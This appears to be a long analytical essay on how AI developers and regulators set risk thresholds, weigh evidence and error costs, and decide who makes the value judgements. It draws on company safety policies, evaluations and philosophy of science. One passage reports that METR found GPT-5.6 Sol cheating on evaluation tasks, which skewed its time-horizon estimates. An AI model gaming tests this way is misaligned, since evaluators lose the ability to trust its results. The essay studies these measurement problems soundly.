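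The main obstacle is that the estimates are poor, because there have been few incidents to learn from and researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about would-be attackers and weak points in society's defences. Developers also gain from low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to judge single steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that nobody controls the final figure.

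Some critics object that a general-purpose technology, like electricity, has too many consequences for its maker to answer for them all. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already deals with this problem by not holding people liable for everything they help to cause. A regulator could restrict the threshold to harms that follow directly from developing or using AI, which would leave out workers who lose their jobs to it. It could also count only harm within 12 months, to fit the business year, but that would exclude the harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Rules like these make the estimate manageable, but they also mean that some victims do not count towards the limit.

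The proposal's threshold only informs decisions, which weakens the discipline of setting a limit in advance. The developer can still override the limit after seeing the result and cite the unreliable estimate as an excuse. Koessler and colleagues could answer that an unreliable estimate should not bind anyone. A duty to notify a regulator would preserve some of the discipline, because the developer would have to explain its decision to an outsider.

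The last objection they raise to risk thresholds is that somebody has to make difficult value judgements. They accept this but point out that developers already make such judgements, without stating them, whenever they release a model. They describe three trade-offs that remain even for someone who accepts the rest of the proposal.

One trade-off is between harms and benefits. International shipping regulators calculated the ratio of deaths to company revenue in aviation, using revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a scientific discovery made with AI may help millions of people who never pay the developer.

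A government also has to decide how the cost of safeguards should affect the threshold. It could loosen the threshold when safeguards are expensive, but this would favour the models that are hardest to make safe. Or it could set a fixed maximum risk and consider cost only for risks below it, as regulators do when they combine an upper limit with a requirement to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

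The third is how to handle uncertainty about all of this. A stricter threshold provides a margin of safety but holds back more models that would have done no harm. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin where the harm would be more serious and irreversible. Perfect knowledge would remove the need for a margin but leave the other two trade-offs in place.

### Choosing a baseline for marginal risk

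Criminals attacked computers long before they had AI, so it makes sense to limit the risk that a model adds, called its marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what baseline to measure this against. It could be a world without AI or a world with today's AI models, either including or excluding the developer's own earlier models.

Suppose amateurs who tried to build a certain weapon had a 2 per cent chance of success in 2021. With the AI models now on sale they have a 6 per cent chance, and with a new model they would have a 7 per cent chance. That is 5 percentage points above the 2021 baseline but only 1 above the current one. A developer that allows an increase of at most 2 points would have to hold the model back if it used the 2021 baseline, but could release it if it used the current one. If ten developers in turn each release a model that adds 1 point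 to the current baseline at the time, all ten comply with the limit, and the chance of success rises by 10 points.

The argument for the current baseline is that holding back a model prevents little harm when criminals can use another one that is almost as good. Every developer can truthfully say this, so the total risk can keep rising. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if the baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

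OpenAI compares how much a model helps with biological weapons to how much the tools available in 2021 did, so the baseline does not rise over time. But a fixed baseline will eventually flag models that provide only information people could easily find elsewhere.

Other clauses can also make a company's safeguards depend on what its competitors do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that both OpenAI and Anthropic could consider their rivals' practices when judging their own safeguards. In the May 2025 version they graded, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

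Researchers might one day measure the 2, 6 and 7 per cent figures in the example, but whether to subtract the 2 or the 6 depends on what a developer owes people whom others have already endangered.

### What the companies have written

Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of three leading developers as they stood in July 2026. In shortened form, they were:

| Developer and policy date | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
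|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
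| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, February and April 2026 | None | Lower threshold: can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Upper threshold: can "significantly help" stronger teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |

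OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the harm that would follow. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold but not Google DeepMind's if attackers had little access to it or defenders were well prepared.

"Severe" could mean very different amounts of harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. Stelling and colleagues found no definition of the word in Google DeepMind's policy. Even OpenAI's definition doesn't specify what probability of such harm the company would accept.

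"Significantly help" and "meaningful" do not specify how much help counts. An AI model could help by saving a trained biologist a week in the library, or by correcting the one mistake that would have ruined an amateur's experiment. A developer could measure the help as time saved, errors avoided or a higher chance of success, but would still have to decide how much is significant.

Anthropic had this problem with its own wording. Its April 2026 report accompanying Claude Opus 4.7, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, said that the company's upper biological threshold, taken "at face value", would already cover Opus 4.7 and many other models. Anthropic considered that reading too literal and said it "does not map on to the safety risks" its policy is about. It concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold and expected to revise the wording. Anterola and colleagues say Anthropic was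 treating the wording as a poor proxy for the risk. Anthropic also found it hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold, which it has treated as crossed since May 2025 as a precaution.

Anthropic may well be right about what it meant by the threshold, but someone who had only the written text could reasonably have reached the opposite conclusion. The decision therefore depended on the company's own judgement about which dangers matter.

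In the grades Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025, eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. No company stated how much risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity, and none scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model into answering.

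These grades measure how much a policy commits a company to on paper. They do not measure what the company does in practice or whether its thresholds are in the right place, as the graders acknowledge. A company could improve its grade for numerical thresholds by writing down a badly chosen number. The grades also predate Anthropic's current policy, which replaced the graded one in February 2026.

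One of the few numerical thresholds concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI's threshold is met when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold for all developers, which is met when AI progress runs at five or more times its trend rate for at least three months. An outsider could check this if there were an agreed measure of progress, but the threshold includes no estimate of harm. The researchers chose it because it fits thresholds the three companies had already accepted. That is a good reason to expect agreement, but it doesn't show that progress at four times the trend would be safe.

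### The same test under two policies

Two releases in April 2026 show how much can depend on whether a policy contains a threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified the model as "High" for cyber risk, introduced safeguards, started an access programme for trusted users and published the results.

Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same test. The UK's AI Security Institute reported 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts that month, and a later evaluation found 6 in 10. Anterola and colleagues judged that the model also met OpenAI's definition of "High". It triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic had recognised that cyber abilities could pose serious risks but left the threshold undecided, and it dropped the category in the February 2026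 version.

The contrast is between the companies' written commitments. Anthropic continued to test its models' cyber abilities, and a company can restrict a model without a rule requiring it to. But an outsider who knew the test results could have predicted from OpenAI's policy that the company would add safeguards, and could not have predicted Anthropic's response from its policy.

The gap in scores is weaker evidence than it looks. If two equally capable models had eight successes between them in 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as 2 and 6 would occur by chance about one time in six.

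### How scoring rules change the result

In the same test, both models also completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. A tester who reports average progress would therefore call them equal, even though Mythos Preview finished three times as many attacks. Counting finished attacks makes sense if only a complete break-in does damage, but average progress may be more informative if a human criminal could take over where the model got stuck.

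The result also depends on the computing budget. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never completes the attack at one budget might complete it at a larger one, so a threshold is incomplete without a specified budget.

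Cheating made an even larger difference to the results that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

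Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds without cheating four times, fails three times and gets the answer by cheating three times. Its success rate is 40 per cent if the tester counts cheating as failure, 57 per cent if the tester discards the runs with cheating, and 70 per cent if the tester counts cheating as success.

A customer who wants working software would count a faked result as a failure. Someone worried about what a model might do to reach a goal could reasonably count it as a success, or treat the cheating as the most important finding. If a policy required extra safeguards above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of METR's figures but not under the lowest. More test runs would narrow the uncertainty around each figure but would not show which one the policy should use.

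### Scores without likelihood or severity

Many safety tests record only whether a model passed or failed. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and found that 79 per cent relied on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity scale.

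The researchers show what adding likelihood can do, using results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It failed to refuse 2.2 per cent of harmful requests about self-harm and 15.2 per cent of those about sexual content, a sevenfold difference. In a large collection of real conversations, however, requests about self-harm made up 0.05 per cent of the total and requests about sexual content 5.93 per cent. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests are gives about 1 harmful reply per 90,000 requests for self-harm and 1 per 110 for sexual content, which is a difference of roughly 800 times. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, but it does not follow from the paper's own inputs.)

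That calculation still leaves out severity. One dangerous reply to someone considering self-harm may matter more than hundreds of explicit stories, and the conversation data cannot show how many stories would matter as much as that one reply.

Yu and colleagues include both factors in their trial benchmark, which covers American teenagers who ask AI models for help with their mental health. They grade each scenario from 0 to 3 and, with advice from experts, convert the grades to weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. A scenario at grade 3 therefore counts ten times as much as one at grade 1. An expert who preferred a weight of 0.2 for grade 1 would be disagreeing about priorities, not correcting an error.

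In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies in 12.5 per cent of cases. But the estimated potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as high, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. The researchers stress that these are estimates of exposure, not counts of teenagers harmed. A model's popularity should count against it only if the limit applies to total harm rather than to each conversation.

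Even a benchmark with good weights measures safety indirectly. Its designers first replace a broad idea such as "toxicity" with a set of prompts, and then reduce the replies to a score. Yu and colleagues call this a "proxy-of-a-proxy" and note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm. They also found that 68 per cent of the benchmarks test single exchanges, although people often hold long conversations with AI models.

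A test does not have to measure severity and likelihood itself, though. In the process Koessler and colleagues describe, the risk threshold accounts for severity and the risk model for likelihood, so the final test can be a plain pass or fail. Leaving them out of the test is a problem when nobody has specified them elsewhere, which seems to be common. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Nor did any of them show in advance that its thresholds would keep the remaining risk within a stated tolerance.

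*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a different order in established risk management, where an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it identifies or analyses particular risks. The paper warns that emerging AI safety practices often fit badly with this process and may undermine it. It sorts the open problems into missing scientific consensus, conflicts with established risk management, and poor implementation. It has no separate category for disagreement about how much harm to accept, which could persist after researchers had solved all the problems in these three categories.

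### Why developers test capability anyway

Developers have a good reason to rely on capability tests because they can run them now. Koessler and colleagues recommend capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards because evaluations are much less uncertain than risk estimates. Another laboratory could repeat the simulated network attack to check the result, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no record to correct the guess that 20 groups a year will attempt one. If developers waited for reliable risk estimates, they might release many models with no threshold at all.

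This argument supports testing capability but does not show where to put the threshold. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that is. The resulting thresholds can be too strict, for example if attackers cannot get access to the model, or too lenient, for example if more people want to misuse it than the company assumed.

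Anterola and colleagues propose that all developers add safeguards when a model completes the simulated network attack even once under fixed test conditions. No model had done so before 2026, and they argue that a line between no successes and one is harder to dispute than a line at a particular success rate, such as 5 per cent.

Whether a model counts as never or sometimes succeeding still depends on how many times the tester tries. The researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't trigger safeguards. But with the statistical method they name, a single success is always enough to meet that condition. A model that completes the attack once in 100 attempts on average would have about a 10 per cent chance of triggering safeguards in ten attempts, and a 63 per cent chance in a hundred. The researchers require the number of attempts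 to be fixed in advance, but the choice of number still partly determines the threshold.

Their trigger, a model's first complete attack, would make a useful alarm because it is public and the same for every company. But it marks a milestone in what AI can do, and the danger to the public may become unacceptable well before or after it. A developer could keep the trigger and also publish the amount of harm it is meant to prevent, with the risk model that connects the two. Critics could then argue that the amount is too high or the connection too weak. If the developer publishes only the trigger, critics can check whether the model completed the attack, but not whether that was the right time to act.

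## Deciding how much evidence is enough

A model that fails the simulated network attack ten times in a row may still be able to complete it. The tester can run more tests, but at some point somebody has to decide how to treat the model. Deciding too soon may let a dangerous model through, and waiting for more certainty may hold back a harmless one. Philosophers call the risk of either mistake "inductive risk", because it arises whenever a conclusion goes beyond the evidence for it. They have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can avoid judging how bad each mistake would be.

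### Rudner's argument

The argument got its classic form from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It has four steps:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

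Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. Others had already pointed out that scientists choose their topics and have prejudices. Defenders of value-free science could grant both points, because choosing a topic comes before the research and prejudice is a failing that good scientists try to overcome. They could not so easily set aside the decision to accept a hypothesis.

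In Rudner's main example, people would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison, but would accept on much weaker evidence that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Statisticians make a similar choice when they set a significance level. At the common 5 per cent level, researchers who test a harmless substance will wrongly report an effect about one time in twenty. Rudner quoted a textbook of his day as saying there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that was sure enough.

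### Choices inside a study

Rudner wrote mostly about the last step of an inquiry, accepting the result. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to the earlier steps of choosing a method, describing the data and interpreting them. Her example was research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products, cause cancer. The researchers had to choose a significance level, agree on one reading of ambiguous data, and decide whether to assume a safe dose exists.

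How researchers classify ambiguous data can change a study's result, as an invented experiment shows. Researchers expose 50 rats to a chemical and keep 50 others away from it. A pathologist finds clear tumours in 8 exposed rats and 3 unexposed ones, and possible tumours in another 6 exposed rats and 1 unexposed one. If the pathologist counts only the clear tumours, the result is 8 against 3, which chance could easily explain. Adding the possible ones makes it 14 against 4, which is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Including them makes a false alarm more likely and a missed danger less likely, even if the pathologist is not thinking about public health. METR faced the same sort of choice when it had to decide how to count the runs in which an AI model cheated.

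Douglas argues that when such an error would have consequences outside science, researchers should take them into account. Her extension makes the argument harder to rebut, because any probability researchers calculate already depends on the pathologist's choice.

### Reporting probabilities

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) used Rudner's argument to reach a different conclusion. He argued that if nobody can accept a hypothesis without judging how bad a mistake would be, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. They should report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do.

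In Jeffrey's example, a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine and finds a 1 in 10,000 chance that it contains live virus. A doctor about to inoculate children might find that risk far too high, while a vet about to inoculate pet monkeys might accept it. Whether the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Applying the doctor's standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet. But if the scientist reports only the probability, both can make their own decision.

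Rudner had answered this three years earlier. He argued that determining that the probability is 1 in 10,000 means accepting the hypothesis that it is 1 in 10,000, and that accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than hypotheses about vaccines. He still counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

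Jeffrey's argument is stronger than Rudner's as long as the probability is only a private belief. A person can be 90 per cent confident that it will rain without having accepted any claim about their own confidence. But an adviser has to report something. The adviser could write "1 in 10,000" or "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000", or spend another month checking first, and each choice has consequences for the children. Steele defends Rudner's conclusion in roughly this form in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. She agrees that critics were right about his original argument, but argues that scientists who advise policy-makers cannot avoid value judgements, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

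### Hedging until the claim is safe

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) accepts much of the argument. If scientists had to give policy-makers plain answers on incomplete evidence, such as "dioxins cause cancer", they would have to choose how much risk of error to accept, and the facts could not settle that choice. But Betz denies that they have to give plain answers. They can instead report a range, say what follows if there is no safe dose, or state that they cannot exclude a certain outcome. Unlike Jeffrey, he does not require them to give a probability.

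Betz's model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its report writers, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the poorest, scientists barely understand a process. In the next, they know only whether a quantity will rise or fall. In the remaining four, they can give, in turn, an order of magnitude, a range, a probability, and a full probability distribution. Writers should report only what their state of knowledge supports. Betz points out that an honest report of ignorance is itself well supported. He favors this approach because he wants elected institutions, not a handful of experts, to set a society's goals.

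Douglas had anticipated this reply. She wrote that a scientist who describes the uncertainty must still judge that the description is accurate enough. Betz answers that this doubt applies to every statement, even that coal burns. In his view, scientists can weaken a claim until it is as secure as the facts everyone already acts on, and any remaining doubt makes no practical difference.

That works for most decisions, but it relies on a standard of certainty that suits ordinary stakes. Someone buying coal can ignore a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong, but a 1 in 100,000 chance that the bomb would destroy the world would have mattered a great deal to the Manhattan Project's scientists.

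Hedging also makes advice less useful. "This model might help somebody build a weapon" is true of many models and gives a regulator almost no guidance. Betz would say that if this is all anyone knows, the regulator should hear it. Usually, though, the adviser knows a little more and has to decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough to include it.

### The exchange of 2019

In *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (2019), Brian MacGillivray, who studies risk regulation at Cardiff University, argued that the whole debate had misunderstood the work of risk assessors, who mostly estimate risks and seldom accept or reject hypotheses. Regulators once asked yes-or-no questions. The Delaney Clause in American food law, for example, banned any additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Chemists then found far more carcinogens in food than expected, some much more potent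 than others, so regulators now usually ask how large a risk is and what each response would cost.

MacGillivray argues that assessors should aim only at accuracy. Where they are unsure of an assumption, they should vary it and show how much the result changes. Values come in afterwards, when somebody openly compares the options. He adds that assessors cannot weigh how serious an error would be without knowing what the government will do with their estimate. Overestimating the risk of a flood may lead to an unnecessary evacuation plan or the unnecessary resettlement of a town. Others may later use the same estimate for purposes nobody foresaw.

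He also complains that philosophers treat excessive regulation as harmful only to industry, when it can also harm the public. Strict testing of new drugs protects patients from side effects, but some patients who urgently need a drug get it too late.

Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that philosophers have often oversimplified regulation and that formal methods are valuable. But an analyst who runs several models still has to choose which models and how many, and MacGillivray himself grants that assessors can rarely capture every source of uncertainty formally. A report should be both informative and free of error, and Hicks and colleagues see the tension between these aims as the main problem. Each qualification that makes an error less likely also makes the report less informative, and no formula determines the right balance.

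They also disagree about uncertain probabilities. MacGillivray holds that uncertainty about a probability becomes part of the probability. Suppose an analyst thinks two models are equally likely to be right, and one gives a 2 per cent chance of a leak while the other gives 10 per cent. The analyst can report the average, 6 per cent. Hicks and colleagues would reply that this figure is a further claim, which could also be wrong. If the first model deserved nine times the weight of the second, the answer would be 2.8 per cent, and a third model might change it again.

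Rudner's first premise does not hold as he stated it, because scientists can often report an estimate without accepting or rejecting anything. His second premise does hold, and so does the claim that the evidence people need depends on how serious a mistake would be. Jeffrey's own vaccine example relies on that claim. Douglas's extension holds in a weaker form, because assessors can show what difference their largest choices make but cannot do so for every small one.

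Losing the first premise, that scientists accept hypotheses, matters less for safety standards than for science. A physicist can leave a hypothesis at 80 per cent probability indefinitely, but a regulator has to decide whether to approve a reactor, and a company has to decide whether to release a finished AI model. Waiting for better evidence means holding the reactor or model back in the meantime.

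### What each mistake costs

Jeffrey used a standard rule for such decisions, which is to choose the action with the best expected result. If there are only two actions, the rule gives an exact answer to how much evidence is enough. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. Restricting a harmless model costs C1, and releasing a dangerous one costs C2:

| | Model is dangerous | Model is harmless |
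|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 0 | C1 |
| Release | C2 | 0 |

The expected cost of restricting is (1 − *p*) × C1, and the expected cost of releasing is *p* × C2. Restricting is better when

*p* × C2 > (1 − *p*) × C1

which rearranges to

*p* > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If missing a danger and restricting a model needlessly are equally bad, the government should restrict the model when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If missing a danger is 99 times as bad, the government should restrict the model when the probability of danger is above 1 ÷ 100, or 1 per cent. Criminal courts treat a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. Someone who thinks it is ten times worse should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent.

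Two officials can therefore agree that a model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous and still disagree about releasing it. One thinks a missed danger is 9 times as bad as a needless restriction, which sets the threshold for restricting the model at 10 per cent, and would release it. The other thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad, which sets the threshold at 1 per cent, and would not. A test that narrowed the estimate to between 4 and 6 per cent would not settle their disagreement, because that whole range lies between the two thresholds.

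MacGillivray's complaint about regulation matters here because C1 can include deaths. If restricting a harmless model would delay a treatment and lead to 100 deaths, and releasing a dangerous one would lead to 900, restriction is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 10 per cent. His point about knowing the response matters too, because the amount of evidence needed depends on what the response would be. Suppose a missed danger would do 99 units of harm, while extra monitoring of a harmless model would do 1 and withholding it altogether would do 33. If either measure would prevent all the harm from a dangerous model, monitoring is worthwhile above a probability of 1 per cent, but withholding the model, if that were the only measure available, would be worthwhile only above 25 per cent.

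The rule needs a probability, and for new kinds of danger nobody may have a credible one. A cautious alternative, minimax, is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. With losses of 1 and 99, it favours restricting however small the chance of danger. Jeffrey thought minimax too extreme to be useful as a general rule, since it treats nature as an opponent. But he accepted that people should sometimes be that cautious and admitted that nobody had said when.

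### When one success is enough

The common trigger for cyber safeguards proposed by Anterola and colleagues contains a choice of this kind. One success is enough to set it off, because that lifts the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's success rate above zero. The interval they specify, known as Clopper–Pearson, starts at the lowest true rate that would produce a result at least as good as the observed one with a reasonable probability, usually 2.5 per cent. After one success in ten attempts, that rate is the *r* for which

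1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.025

which gives *r* = 0.25 per cent. After one success in a hundred, it is 0.025 per cent. Both are tiny, but both are above zero. With no successes the lower end is exactly zero. The table shows how much the number of attempts matters:

| Attempts | Chance of triggering if the true success rate is 5% | Highest true rate still plausible after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 31% |
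| 50 | 92% | 7% |
| 100 | 99% | 4% |

A tester who makes ten attempts will miss a model with a 5 per cent success rate more often than not. With fifty attempts, the tester will catch it about nine times in ten. How many attempts to require depends on what the extra ones cost and how bad it would be to miss such a model.

Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as having success rates below 5 per cent, based on ten failed attempts by each model. They may well be right, since both models got stuck about halfway or earlier. But ten failures alone are not enough to establish a rate that low, because they are compatible with a true rate of up to 31 per cent.

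A regulator could reverse the burden of proof and require safeguards *unless* the upper end of the interval is below 5 per cent. Even a model that never succeeded would need 72 attempts to pass that test. The two rules use the same statistical method and confidence level, yet if a model fails all ten attempts, the first requires nothing and the second requires safeguards. A developer that wants to avoid safeguards would make as few attempts as possible under the first rule, but would make more under the second if its model is weak.

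### Precautionary classifications

AI developers sometimes act before they have proof of danger. In August 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" for biological risk without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. Anthropic had done something similar that May with its own lower biological threshold.

The error-cost rule can justify this. "High" leads to safeguards, not a ban, so a false alarm does relatively little harm, while a missed danger could kill thousands of people. A false alarm still does some harm, because a model that refuses dangerous questions about viruses will also refuse some vaccine researchers.

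In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and in September it classified the model at that level. "Cannot rule out" is an incomplete standard of evidence, because no number of failed attempts at a task would exclude every possible success rate. After ten failures, nobody can rule out a rate of 31 per cent, or after a hundred, 3 per cent. A company that uses the phrase for one model and not for another must therefore have some probability in mind below which it stops worrying. If it published that probability, outsiders could ask whether it made sense given the consequences of overestimating or underestimating a model's abilities.

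### One laboratory trial, two burdens of proof

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. A later analysis estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical single task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

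The results prove neither that the model is dangerous, which some people would require before stopping a release, nor that it is safe, which others would require before allowing one. The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure, and the interval for single tasks includes 1, which would mean that AI gave no help. But the interval also includes 2, so AI might have doubled a novice's chance of success, and Anthropic looked for a doubling in its own trials.

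Both readers have understood the statistics correctly. The error-cost rule allows positions between theirs, but applying it requires probabilities. If the interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly an 85 per cent chance that AI helped at all, a 41 per cent chance that it raised success by more than half, and a 13 per cent chance that it more than doubled it.

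If only a doubling counts as dangerous, 13 per cent is far above a bar of 1 per cent and far below a bar of 50 per cent. If any help counts, 85 per cent is above both. The verdict therefore depends on how much help is too much and on which of the two mistakes is worse, and by how much. The trial could not settle either question. A larger trial would narrow the interval and might bring the readers together, for instance by showing that the true figure was close to 1 or well above 2. If the figure turned out to be exactly 1.4, they could still disagree indefinitely about whether that much help was dangerous.

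The trial also used models from mid-2025. Anyone who applies the result to a newer model has to guess how much more help that model gives, and recruiting more novices would not have reduced that uncertainty. Success at ordinary laboratory tasks is different from making a weapon, so a developer who cites the trial as evidence of safety and a critic who cites it as evidence of danger both have to infer how one relates to the other.

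### How much testing to require

Regulators can often ask for another test before deciding whether to restrict a model or allow its release. Under the EU's AI Act, companies with the most advanced general-purpose models have had to evaluate them for large-scale risks since August 2025. EU law also requires such demands to be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) drew on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office to work out what proportionality means for testing.

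A proportionate evaluation must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it gives a minimum amount of useful information about the risk. It is necessary only if no equally informative test would be less of a burden; otherwise, the regulator may not demand it. It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit.

They apply these conditions to three existing tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which pieces of code contain the flaws. BountyBench is closer to the conditions that security experts work in but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and seems to be the most expensive. Each can provide information that the others could not provide more cheaply, so any of them could be "necessary", depending on how much the regulator needs to know.

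The researchers suggest starting with the cheap test and moving to the others if the results look worrying. If a model fails even when it knows where to look, it is unlikely to succeed in the real world, whereas a success shows much less. Invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous before anyone tests it. A dangerous model would fail the easy test 2 per cent of the time and a harmless one 60 per cent of the time:

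- After a failure, the chance of danger is 0.004 ÷ (0.004 + 0.48), or about 0.8 per cent.
- After a success, it is 0.196 ÷ (0.196 + 0.32), or about 38 per cent.

With a bar of 1 per cent, failing the test is enough to clear the model. If a missed danger were 999 times as bad as a needless restriction, the bar would be 0.1 per cent, and the regulator would need a harder test even after the model failed this one.

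Mougan and colleagues would continue testing until evaluators have "sufficient confidence in their risk estimate", but they do not say how much confidence is sufficient. They connect this with the precautionary principle, which they say gives considerable weight to further testing while confidence is too low. They want better ways to measure what evaluators learn from a test and what it costs, and they acknowledge that balancing the two will still require a normative judgement.

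The costs of the two mistakes also affect how much a test is worth. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, restricting it needlessly would cost £10 million, and missing a danger would cost £100 million. Releasing it has an expected cost of £5 million and restricting it £9.5 million, so without more evidence the regulator should release it. A perfect test would avoid the expected cost of release, so it is worth up to £5 million. If missing a danger would cost £1 billion, the regulator should restrict the model, and a perfect test is worth up to £9.5 million. Imperfect tests are worth less, and a test whose result could not change the decision is worth nothing for that decision.

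The researchers would also weigh the burden relative to the company's size and capacity. A £5 million test that a large developer could easily afford might ruin a small one. But a small company's model poses the same danger if it is equally capable and just as widely available. A regulator who lets the small company do less testing accepts a higher chance of missing that danger so that small companies can stay in business.

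## Deciding who makes the value judgements

When a regulator lets small AI companies do less testing, the decision is binding because a law gave the regulator the job of making it, and because a court or legislature can overturn it. An economist could recommend the same policy for equally good reasons, but nobody would have to follow it.

Consent gives others the authority to make these value judgements, within limits, but expertise alone does not. A climber, for example, can accept a risk that nobody else may impose on her. Risks to the general public rarely have everyone's consent, so democracies rely on a substitute. Voters choose a legislature, the legislature gives an agency a limited task, and the agency must hear objections, publish its reasons and obey the courts. The result can still be unfair, since a majority could vote to put every dangerous plant beside the same poor district.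 But the people who lose such a vote know who made the decision and can try to reverse it.

Several kinds of body could decide how much risk from AI is acceptable:

| Who decides | What it can legitimately decide | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Which harms the law covers, what to ban, and how much risk the public must bear | Time and technical knowledge to set detailed limits and keep revising them; any mandate from people abroad |
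| Regulator | Detailed limits, within the task the legislature set | Authority beyond that task; often, information that only companies hold |
| Standards body | How to measure, test and document a risk | A mandate from the people exposed to it |
| Company | How to meet a limit, and whether to be stricter than the law | Authority over outsiders; independence from its own profits |
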